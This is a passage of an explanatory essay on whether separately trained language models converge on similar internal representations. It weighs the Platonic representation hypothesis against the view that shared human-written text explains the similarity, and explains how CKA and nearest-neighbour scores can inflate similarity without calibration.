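# Does human-written training text explain why language models develop similar internal structure?

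## What is said to converge inside language models

Large language models are neural networks that learn from text to predict how a text continues. When researchers compare the insides of two models trained separately, often by different companies, they repeatedly find that both represent the same words and sentences in similar ways. Researchers usually call this convergence, and they disagree about its cause. One explanation is that any capable network would settle on much the same structure because that structure mirrors the world. Another is that the models resemble each other because people wrote all the text they learned from. Judging between these explanations requires knowing exactly what is similar.

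### Activations, layers and features

Text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "the capital of France is", for example, a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computation) to make that token slightly more probable. The model develops internal representations of things like France or capitals as a by-product of getting better at prediction, without anyone specifying them.

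A language model has a series of layers between its input and its forecast. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then updates the lists and passes them on. These numbers are the model's activations, and the list at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer. In Pythia-70m, a small model released for experiments by the research group EleutherAI, each list has 512 numbers.

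A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, or an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point. Researchers talk of geometry because inputs can lie near each other or far apart in this space. *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) gives the example of "dog", which in a typical language model lies fairly close to "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from "molasses".

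Layers also contain neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming list x, adds a constant b and passes the result through a fixed curve σ, so its activation is σ(w · x + b), where w is the neuron's weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, describes some neurons that respond almost only to one thing, such as curves at a particular angle, and another that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Partly because of such mixed cases, the essay defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations, that is, a weighted combination of neurons, which may or may not be a single neuron. A network can hold more features than it has neurons, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, and the network can spread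 its features over these.

### Why nobody can compare two models number by number

Imagine two models that use only two numbers per word.

| Word | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 0) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| cat | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| jellyfish | (0, 4) | (−3.2, 2.4) |

None of the entries match. In the raw numbers, model B's "dog" is 2.7 units from model A's "dog", which is farther away than model A's "cat". But model B is model A rotated by about 53 degrees, so the distances between words are the same in both models: 1 from dog to cat, about 4.2 from cat to jellyfish, and 5 from dog to jellyfish.

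Next-token prediction does not rule out such a rotation. A layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a weight matrix W. If we rotate every vector by a matrix R and undo the rotation in the weights, the product is unchanged, because (WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx. If this is done consistently through the network, the two models make identical predictions on every text, though their internal vectors look unrelated. Normalisation steps complicate the algebra a little. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the function σ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would mix them. But their order can still be shuffled if the weights are reordered to match, so there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one model to correspond to neuron 17 in another.

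Real models appear to differ by rotations. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) examined nine copies of Pythia-70m trained on the same text with different seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features of which few are active at once, on one copy and then applied it to another. It reconstructed the other copy's activations less accurately than a constant guess at their average. He then fitted a Procrustes rotation, the rotation that best maps one model's representations onto the other's without stretching them. With this rotation applied, the same autoencoder recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance, almost as much as on the copy it was trained on. The rotations looked statistically like random draws. The paper is a preprint on very small models, and McCann leaves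 open whether models a hundred times larger behave the same way.

To compare two models, researchers run the same inputs through both, record how close together each model places every pair of inputs, and check whether the results match. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". When researchers report that two models converge, they usually mean that the models match in this sense, up to a rotation or some other simple map.

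### Neurons, geometry and mechanisms

When researchers say that language models converge, some mean that individual neurons or features recur from model to model, some that models represent whole sets of inputs with the same geometry, and some that models compute their answers by the same mechanism. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Convergence is weak for individual neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which is about as favourable a case for convergence as one could construct. Over 100 million tokens, they measured how strongly each neuron correlated with its best match in each other model, then subtracted the correlation they found after randomly rotating that model's neurons. A little over 1 per cent of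 neurons in the medium-sized version (1,253 of 98,304) and about 4 per cent in the small version exceeded their threshold, which they admit is a matter of choice. The neurons that recurred mostly had a plain interpretation. For example, one is active when the previous token contains a comma, and another is active in medical text.

Language models seem far more alike in their geometry than in their individual neurons. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared five models by computing a table of similarities among 21 emotions for each one. The tables were nearly identical even where the coordinates differed. This is compatible with the scarcity of matching neurons, because two models can arrange the emotions in the same way while spreading that arrangement over quite different neurons.

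Mechanisms converge only partly. A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a computation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group composition, a family of mathematical operations that includes adding hours on a clock face. They worked backwards from the weights and found that the networks consistently learned one general algorithm, but which of the algorithm's possible circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

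Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, found a comparable split in two production models for writing code, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. He took 58 constructs from the programming language Python and 57 from Rust. For each construct, such as a loop, he measured what share of the neurons active on it stayed inactive when its keyword, such as "for", appeared only in a comment or a string. The constructs ranked similarly in the two models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean the same order. But the signal for a construct was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in the Qwen model and around layers 6 and 7 in the DeepSeek model. Wilam notes that he cannot tell from only two models whether architecture, data or chance explains this difference in layers.

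Evidence of convergence at one of these levels is therefore not evidence of convergence at another. Two networks can place the same inputs close together by different computations, and they can run the same algorithm on different neurons. Even highly correlated neurons can represent different features. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies.

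### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

The idea is older than large language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) examined whether image classifiers that start from different random weights, and end up performing about equally well, also end up alike inside. They trained four networks of the same design on the same photographs, and the accuracies fell between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. They then paired the neurons of two networks by correlation. In the first layer, 17 per cent of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37, 63 and 92 per cent over the next three layers, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

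A neuron without a counterpart in the other network might represent something only its own network had learned, or the two networks might divide the same content differently among their neurons. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each neuron in one network from a few neurons in the other. This worked in the first two layers, where the predictions needed an average of 4.7 and 2.5 neurons, respectively. In deeper layers, the predictions were poor even with no limit on the number of neurons, and the researchers could not explain why. They concluded that the networks share certain low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular axes within them, and that only some features form reliably.

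Five years later, Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general conjecture, the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Much of the practical interest in it comes from interpretability, the attempt to explain networks in terms of their parts. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a periodic table of features once and consult it for every new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to start again each time. Their evidence was a couple of simple visual features, including the curve detectors, which they had seen in several architectures and in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. They called this evidence "anecdotal" but still thought the hypothesis was likely true, while allowing that simple visual features might be the exception.

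Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the boldest version of the claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They moved it from features and circuits to geometry, and from networks that process one kind of data to networks in general. They argue that photographs and captions are different projections of the same world, and that models trained on either are converging on one statistical model of that world. The name alludes to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. The hypothesis claims both that models grow more alike as they grow more capable and that they grow towards a representation of reality. Growing similarity among models supports the first claim directly, but the second only with further argument.

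Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could drive the convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so each additional task shrinks the set of solutions a model can end up with, and predicting the next token of arbitrary text amounts to a great many tasks at once. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, two large models are more likely to reach it than two small ones, which may settle on different approximations. But a large model also has more ways to fit the same data, so capacity alone could also make models diverge. The third pressure, a bias towards simplicity, counters this. They argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits, more strongly the larger they are, and that this keeps large models from reaching different, complicated solutions.

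All three pressures would operate on any kind of data. If every task is to predict human prose, they push models towards whatever representation works best for it. To conclude that models converge on a representation of reality, Huh and colleagues assume that, with enough data, fitting the sample improves a model's fit to the process that generated it. This assumption matters a great deal for language models, because the process that generated their data includes the people who wrote it.

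"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges several limits to its claim that models' representations are converging. Some information exists in only one medium: no sentence conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The mathematical argument holds strictly only when every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying events, which neither photographs nor captions do. The researchers suggest a weaker version, in which two models align only as far as the information in their inputs overlaps and their capacity allows. They do not expect the argument to cover systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structure, and they have not seen the same convergence in robotics. When they compared language models with image models, the alignment score rose with the models' ability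 but got no higher than 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the remainder is noise or real difference. Phillip Isola, the group's senior member, told Quanta Magazine that half the research community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

They also concede that models could come out alike because developers made similar choices, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Developers often want systems that reason as people do, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Convergence caused by these choices would be an effect of the learner, meaning everything about a model apart from its data: architecture, training objective, optimiser, size and random starting weights.

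The training data might equally be responsible. Quanta Magazine notes that when models trained on the same data grow more alike as they improve, they may only be getting better at capturing the quirks of that data. Similarity between models trained on different data would be stronger evidence against this explanation. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* lists heavily overlapping training text among the possible reasons for its near-identical tables, but does not choose between them because its measurements could not settle the question. The influence of the text is also hard to separate from that of the world, because a model that learns from text that dogs resemble wolves has learned both a fact about animals and a habit of writers. It remains unclear which parts of the similarity come from the text, the learner, and the world that the text describes.

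## The sceptic's argument and its three versions

A sceptic about convergence accepts that language models resemble each other but thinks this is simply because they were all trained on text that people wrote. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Separately trained language models represent the same inputs in similar ways.
2. They all learned from human text, which has regularities of its own. People write far more about some things than others, and they sort the world into categories that suit them.
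3. Training pushes a model to learn any regularity that helps it predict the next token, whatever the origin of that regularity.
4. Models that learn the same regularities end up with similar representations.
5. Therefore, the similarity shows only what was in the text. It gives no reason to think that a learner with other data would arrive at the same structure.

The sceptic disputes the universal-structure claim, which is that any sufficiently capable learner would develop the same structure, whether or not its data came from humans.

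The sceptic's conclusion can be about evidence or about causes. If it is about evidence, the sceptic is claiming that human text could have produced the similarity, so finding it among language models does little to support the universal-structure claim. A sceptic can defend this without running an experiment. The causal claim is that the text alone did produce the similarity, which is much stronger because it rules out any contribution from the learner.

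The evidential reading is compatible with much of what Huh and colleagues propose. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest version of their hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, from a stronger one in which they recover the structure of reality itself. A language model's observations are generated by people writing, so a sceptic can accept the modest version in full.

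In its fullest form, the argument has three parts. The first is physical scale. Models have representations of dogs and chairs, and not much about quarks, because people live among dogs and chairs. The second is where the data comes from. People photograph and write about what interests them, so an image model and a language model that both represent cars may only have picked up what is common to how people photograph and describe cars. The third is the inductive biases that neural networks share, meaning the tendencies, such as a preference for simple solutions, that a learner brings to any data. On this view, the models have converged on one solution where there may be many, and their similarity is little evidence about whether others exist.

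### What each version predicts

Sceptics can mean different things by "the same text". The narrowest version, the same-documents claim, is that models are alike because their training sets share some or all of their documents. The wider same-authors claim is that even models with no documents in common are alike because people wrote all their training text, which expresses human categories and interests. The widest, the human-filter claim, is that people also select and measure what goes into images and scientific data, so language models' agreement with models trained on those data proves nothing more than their agreement with each other.

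The three versions imply different results as two models share less training data. In the table, "disappears" means that the similarity falls to the level the models would produce without any shared data. The comparison only makes sense if both models are trained on data about the same subject matter.

| What the two models do not share | Same-documents claim | Same-authors claim | Human-filter claim | Universal-structure claim |
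|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Language | Disappears | Remains where speakers share categories | Remains | Remains |
| Modality (text against photographs) | Disappears | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| A human source (one has none) | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Remains |

The same-documents claim is plausible on its face, since commercial developers draw on many of the same public sources, and it is the easiest of the three to test. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats overlap between training sets and overlap between the models' tasks as two possible causes of similarity, so that experimenters can vary each. The claim needs a rule about what counts as the same document. If two newspapers rewrite one agency report, their articles differ in wording but have nearly the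 same content. A sceptic who counts every paraphrase as an overlap is close to making the same-authors claim.

Comparing models trained on different languages partly tests the same-authors claim. Translations aside, a Russian corpus and an English corpus share few documents, but their authors have the same kind of bodies and live on the same planet. Some of their categories differ, however. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian, which requires speakers to distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), where English has the broader word "blue". If authors' categories determine the structure, a Russian model and an English model should represent blue somewhat differently and agree where the two languages have the same categories. This prediction is not firm, because a model can represent a distinction for which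 its language has no single word.

The same-authors claim does not imply that whatever models share should be recognisably human. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction for which people have no adequate concept. Such a finding wouldn't refute the sceptic, because text can contain regularities that its writers never noticed.

The modality row separates the two wider claims. A photograph contains no sentences, so if human prose makes models alike, a model trained only on photographs should not resemble a language model. Someone who replies that people took the photographs has moved to the human-filter claim. That move is legitimate, and evidence against a narrow version is not evidence against a wider one. But it changes the explanation from "the models read the same things" to "everything we record is shaped by us", which needs its own support.

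### Why text cannot separate the world from its authors

A diagram of causes helps here, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

**world → human authors → text → model ← learner**

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule (including the starting weights). All of these except the data belong to the learner.

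The left side of the diagram has only one route from the world to the model, and it passes through human writing. A language model learns about wolves only because someone wrote about them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the association between "dog" and "wolf" in English text has a strength of 0.7, part of it due to the animals and part to the habits of writers. The animals could account for 0.6 and the writers for 0.1, or the reverse. A model that learns the text well will arrive at 0.7 in both cases. Such models would agree perfectly, but we could not infer the split from their agreement, however many we compared.

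To learn the split, researchers need evidence from outside this chain. They could measure the animals independently and compare the results with the model. They could compare authors who differ but describe the same world, as different languages partly allow. Or they could train a model on data about the world that did not come through authors.

The same diagram also counts against the sceptic, because the text has causes of its own. If the world is part of the reason the text is as it is, the similarity can come from both the text and the world. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) base their account of convergence on this point in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They borrow Søgaard's example of someone describing a hiking trip, who will probably use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" because those things occur together on hiking trips. Patterns in the world cause patterns in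 human experience, which cause patterns in text and images, which cause patterns in the models.

Smell offers some evidence that words can follow physical structure this way. Ramidi and Scharp report a study by Kumar and colleagues, who compiled thousands of odorants and the words people use for them, such as "citrus" and "woody". A classifier predicted the category of description from chemical attributes alone, with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the vocabulary of smell reflects chemistry to some degree, and a model that learns how people use that vocabulary will have learned something about molecules. But the prediction is far from perfect, so the descriptions may also depend a good deal on the noses and habits of the people giving them.

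Other examples support the sceptic. Ramidi and Scharp note that "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in an English model, and that its Portuguese counterpart lies near *serpente* and *monstro*. Dragons don't exist, so this agreement must come from the people who tell stories about them, although those people did learn about serpents from the world. Words for sensations are a less extreme case. If you warm one hand, cool the other and then put both into water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. A model that learns how people use "hot" and "cold" is therefore learning in part about human skin.

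Ramidi and Scharp conclude that models share a structure because their data reflect the world as humans experience it, but they reject the idea that this structure is fundamental to reality. Their conclusion is close to the same-authors claim, except that it treats the world as the first cause. They also distinguish whether the shared structure is accurate from whether it is fundamental, and the sceptic should too. A road map can be accurate in every detail even though only a species with cars would draw it. Similarly, models could share a structure because humans wrote their training text and still represent the world accurately.

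*Representing Beauty* (2025) replies with an argument from neuroscience. It argues that common datasets or architectures cannot be the whole explanation, because deep learning models and human brains arrive at similar representational geometries, and that the physical world constrains the brain's own representations. This has some force against the same-documents claim, since human brains don't learn from web crawls, but very little against the same-authors claim. The people who wrote the text belong to the same species as the people whose brains were studied, so if human categories shaped the text, we would expect language models to resemble human brains. The essay itself names shared biology, alongside the physical world, as a constraint on human representations.

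### The text alone

The causal reading of the conclusion depends on the word "alone". On this reading, human text is sufficient for the similarity, so any capable learner trained on that text would develop the same structure. This could be false even if every model were trained on the same books, because two capable learners might form different structures from the same text.

The claim that training text determines internal structure fails for individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues' models all learned from the same text, yet at most a few per cent of neurons recurred across them. The claim is more credible for geometry, where McCann's copies of Pythia matched closely after a rotation. But his copies differed only in their seeds, so we can't tell from the match whether the shared text or the nearly identical learner was responsible.

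Comparisons across architectures suggest that the learner also affects geometry. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares three models that process text from left to right with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which takes in context from both directions. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. The three left-to-right models were consistently more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted the score better than training organisation or data source did. A second measure, based on which inputs lie closest together, did not separate the two groups. The comparison is also not a clean test of sufficiency, because the models did not all learn from one corpus and, as the paper acknowledges, architecture tends to go along with particular data and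 tasks.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models had a CKA of 0.612. The paper takes this to mean that training drives representations apart, and it calls the convergence that survives training a "residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics". If CKA is measuring similarity correctly here, models can be highly similar without human text, and a sceptic who credits the text alone is wrong. But Ramidi and Scharp list several things that can distort CKA, including outliers and having too few inputs for the number of dimensions. A high score between untrained models is reason to suspect a distorted measurement as well as an effect of architecture.

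None of this supports the universal-structure claim, because any similarity that comes from the learner doesn't come from the world either. A sceptic can drop the claim that text alone explains the convergence, say that the text and the learner explain it together, and keep most of the original argument. The fullest form of the argument already does this by including inductive biases. But the sceptic can no longer infer from two models' similar representations that their data must have been similar too.

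### How far the human filter extends

The human-filter claim starts from undisputed facts, some of which Ramidi and Scharp set out. An ordinary photograph records light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, the band visible to humans. People usually take photographs from eye level, and compression software discards details that humans tend not to notice. Audio engineers choose sampling rates to suit human ears. Even brain scans record the signals that researchers have considered relevant. A deep-sea animal that built cameras would produce a different archive.

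It is less clear how much follows from this. A filter that removes information doesn't necessarily create the structure that remains. Photographs leave out infrared light, but that isn't why they show dogs with four legs or the sky above the ground. Selection can sometimes create structure, though. If people mostly photograph dogs with their owners, a model will associate dogs with people more strongly than it should given how dogs actually live, and a language model may have the same bias because people also write about dogs as pets. The human-filter claim is strong when someone can identify a mechanism like this, but the fact that a person took the photograph is weak support by itself.

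Ramidi and Scharp also suggest a deeper filter, the brain. In blind people, the visual cortex is used to read Braille, which suggests that the brain has a general way of organising whatever input it receives. Text, images and audio may align because the same kind of brain shaped all of them. This seems more convincing for text than for photographs, because a writer chooses every word, while a photographer chooses the scene and the moment but not the individual pixels.

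The more serious difficulty is that the claim can expand until no evidence could count against it. People chose to collect every dataset that researchers can train on, and people designed the instruments used to collect it. If that makes the data human, the bottom row of the table is empty and the human-filter claim has no testable consequences. To keep it as a hypothesis about models, a sceptic has to say in advance which human contribution matters and what structure it should leave behind. Any decisive test would have to build in that requirement.

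The sceptics' one positive prediction is that models can also develop other internal structures. A model trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, or on protein folding, might organise its data in ways with no counterpart in a model trained on photographs. That may well be true, but the universal-structure claim allows for it too. A model trained only on proteins has no data from which to learn about chairs, and Huh and colleagues exclude such narrow systems from their hypothesis. A failure to align would favour the sceptics only if both models had data about the same things and people were involved in collecting only one of the datasets.

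### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The strongest opposing view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed. On this view, many different cognitive systems learn similar abstractions because the physical world favours certain summaries over others.

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, explains the idea with a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision only doubled the error, an error of one part in a trillion would be as large as the velocity itself after about 40 collisions. An observer's detailed knowledge of the molecules therefore soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful, because collisions cannot change them. Wentworth argues that this holds for a human, an alien or a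 superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas, not the observer. He calls this the "territory-first" approach.

The argument's central mathematical concept is the natural latent. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to account for its observations but does not observe directly. It is natural if it meets two conditions. First, many separate parts of the system must each reveal it, as many small regions of the gas each give roughly the same value for the energy. Second, it must account for how those parts are related, so that someone who knows it learns nothing more about one part by examining another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two ideal reasoners that have modelled the same environment and make the same predictions about what they observe, though their internal variables may differ. They show that if one reasoner's latents are natural, it can be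 certain that the other can express them in its own terms, and that no weaker conditions would guarantee this without further assumptions.

The sceptic can accept the theorem and point to its assumptions, which are that both reasoners share an environment and already agree in their predictions. For two language models, that environment is text. Where these assumptions hold, the theorem explains why the models' internal variables can be translated into each other, but it would explain this equally well for two models trained only on fairy tales. It doesn't show which features of the text come from the world and which come from the people who wrote it.

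A second answer disputes the gas example. Energy and volume are the right summary for someone who wants to predict the gas as a whole a little later, but another observer might care about finer detail over shorter times. Even the standard definition of entropy requires the physicist to divide a continuous range of positions and velocities into cells whose size classical theory does not determine. This shows that abstractions depend to some extent on the observer's purposes, but not that all abstractions are equally good. A reply to the LessWrong post *natural abstractions are observer dependent* points out that the territory still constrains what maps can be like. For gases, Wentworth seems to have the stronger argument, because no choice of cells will make the total energy of an isolated box change over time.

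It is harder to say how many of a language model's concepts are like energy. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that some abstractions depend on the architecture of the mind that uses them, and suggests "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" as concepts that come more naturally to humans than to AI systems. If that is right, language models may converge on different concepts for different reasons. Two models could share a concept of pressure because any good predictor of gases needs it, and a concept of humour because both were trained on human writing. Models trained only on human text would look equally convergent on both. Wentworth proposes studying networks trained on data from physical systems, ideally images or video, and checking what recurs when the architecture and the dataset change. He describes this work as wide open.

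## How similarity is measured, and what score means nothing

Researchers need a similarity score to test whether two models stop being similar once they no longer share documents, a language or a human source. They also need a null baseline, which is the score the models would get if the effect in question were absent. For example, a score of 0.8 isn't evidence of the effect if unrelated models also score 0.8, but it is strong evidence if they score 0.1.

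### Two ways to score similarity

Suppose researchers run n inputs through two models. They write the first model's activations as a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, and the second model's as Y, and they subtract each column's average. Linear CKA is then

**CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)**

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator is large when inputs whose vectors point the same way in one model also do so in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating all of a model's vectors, or doubling their lengths, leaves the score unchanged, so CKA ignores exactly those differences in coordinates that prevent a comparison number by number.

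The mutual nearest neighbours score works differently. For each input i, researchers list the k inputs closest to it in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and take the average share of the lists that overlaps:

**mutual nearest neighbours = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k**

Here is an example with five words, two neighbours each, and two models so simple that they use a single number per word.

| Word | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
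|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | wolf, cat | 0 | cat, wolf | 2 |
| wolf | 1 | dog, cat | 4 | car, cat | 1 |
| cat | 3 | wolf, dog | 1 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| bus | 7 | car, cat | 9 | car, wolf | 1 |
| car | 8 | bus, cat | 6 | wolf, bus | 1 |

The models share 7 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.7. But two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average, because each list picks two words out of four. With k neighbours and n inputs, the chance level is k/(n − 1). Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, so chance was about 0.01. Their top score between image and language models was 0.16, which is low in absolute terms but about 16 times chance.

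The neighbour score ignores distances and the order of the names on each list. If we move "bus" and "car" a thousand units further from the animals in model A, every list stays the same and so does the score. Linear CKA responds to distances, and in this example it rises from 0.64 to 0.76. If we make the same move in both models, CKA rounds to 1.00, even though "dog" is still closest to "wolf" in A and to "cat" in B.

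### How unrelated models get high scores

CKA can mislead because its formula squares variances, so a direction with 100 times the variance of another counts 10,000 times as much. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 100, and each has 99 other directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. The shared direction contains only about half of the total variance, yet CKA would be about 0.99 however many inputs we used. A few high-variance directions can therefore make two models look almost identical even when the rest of their directions are unrelated.

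Wide representations can also get a high CKA score when they are unrelated. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) consider two unrelated sets of random vectors, one with d₁ dimensions and the other with d₂, for n inputs. The expected squared size of their cross-covariance (the numerator of CKA, up to a constant) is d₁d₂/(n − 1) rather than zero. Almost any two random vectors in a wide space are nearly at right angles, so both sets represent every input as unlike every other input, and CKA counts this as agreement. If both sets have d dimensions and spread their variance evenly, the baseline CKA score for unrelated vectors is roughly d/(d + n − 1). With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.80.

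More inputs would shrink this baseline, but many studies use about a thousand inputs or fewer on models with thousands of dimensions. Scores can also be inflated when the models do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA between two partly similar sets of random vectors approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, whatever their true similarity.

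The neighbour score does not depend on width in this way, because its chance level depends only on k and n. It does depend on the number of inputs, which is partly why *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons.

Both scores tend to be higher for deeper models. Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and two with 80 layers each have 6,400. The best of 6,400 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 1,024. Neighbouring layers are much alike, so the comparisons aren't all independent, which reduces deeper models' advantage but doesn't remove it. Deeper models also tend to be wider, which raises their raw CKA scores further. A rise in raw CKA with model size therefore doesn't by itself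 support the hypothesis that models become more alike as they grow.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the null baseline directly for each pair of models. The procedure works with any similarity score.

1. Compute the score s on the real data, where row 1 of X and row 1 of Y come from the same input, and so on down the matrices.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that the first model's vector for "dog" is now paired with the second model's vector for, say, "Tuesday". Both models keep their width and their spread of vectors, but the correspondence between them is gone. Compute the score again, and repeat this with at least 200 different shuffles.
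3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones, sort them, and find the threshold τ below which about 95 per cent of them lie. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Report max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)). A perfect score stays at 1, and anything up to the threshold becomes 0.

If the threshold τ is 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25 and a raw CKA of 0.79 becomes 0. When researchers report the highest score among many layer pairs, they have to apply each shuffle to all the layers of the second model at once, record the highest score from each shuffle, and set the threshold from those maxima. If they calibrate each layer pair separately and then pick the best one, the result is still partly inflated.

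Gröger and colleagues used this method to repeat Huh and colleagues' comparison of language models with image models, which covered 204 pairs of models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For a version of CKA that already corrects for small samples, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For mutual nearest neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites these results as its reason for using a local measure based on how highly one model's nearest neighbours rank in the other.

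Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs they place near each other, but not on a common global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The agreement does not extend to exact distances, even between close points. When they used a form of CKA that counts only very close points, most pairs of models were no more similar than expected by chance. The trend in similarity with model ability was clearest for the 10 nearest neighbours and flattened for the nearest 100.

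After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, which is evidence that some global similarity exists. Calibration removed most of the evidence that global similarity increases with ability, though linear CKA still showed a weaker trend, with a correlation of 0.45. These comparisons are between images and text. Two language models might share more of their global geometry, but showing this with CKA would require the same calibration.

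### Untrained models that look more alike than trained ones

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Usama and Chang, makes the strongest published case that learning contributes little to convergence. They tested 16 language models from 8 families on 800 problems, 200 each from benchmarks of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense. For each problem, they recorded every layer's activations at the last input token. Most of their results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

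Usama and Chang's models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. A nearest-neighbour measure gave the same ordering, and so did a comparison that included two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. If models grow alike because they represent the world correctly, we would expect them to be more alike on easy problems in other subjects too. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which reduces the differences between them, but their evidence is a correlation.

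They also found that similarity between models drops sharply partway through the layers. They located the decision layer, the first layer at which a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode problems similarly but answer them in different ways.

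Next, they trained a probe on one model's activations and applied it to another's, to see whether the models represent their own correctness in the same way. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time. With shuffled labels it was right 55 per cent of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. The gain over that guess is small, about three percentage points, and some of it could come from the probe detecting which benchmark a problem belongs to, since models do better on some benchmarks than on others. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of the models' answers, or 5.5 per cent in a second test on a larger set of problems. So even the information the models share seems to have little influence on their answers.

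The most important result for the sceptic is still that untrained networks scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). Usama and Chang attribute this largely to architecture.

### Architecture, inputs or a faulty score

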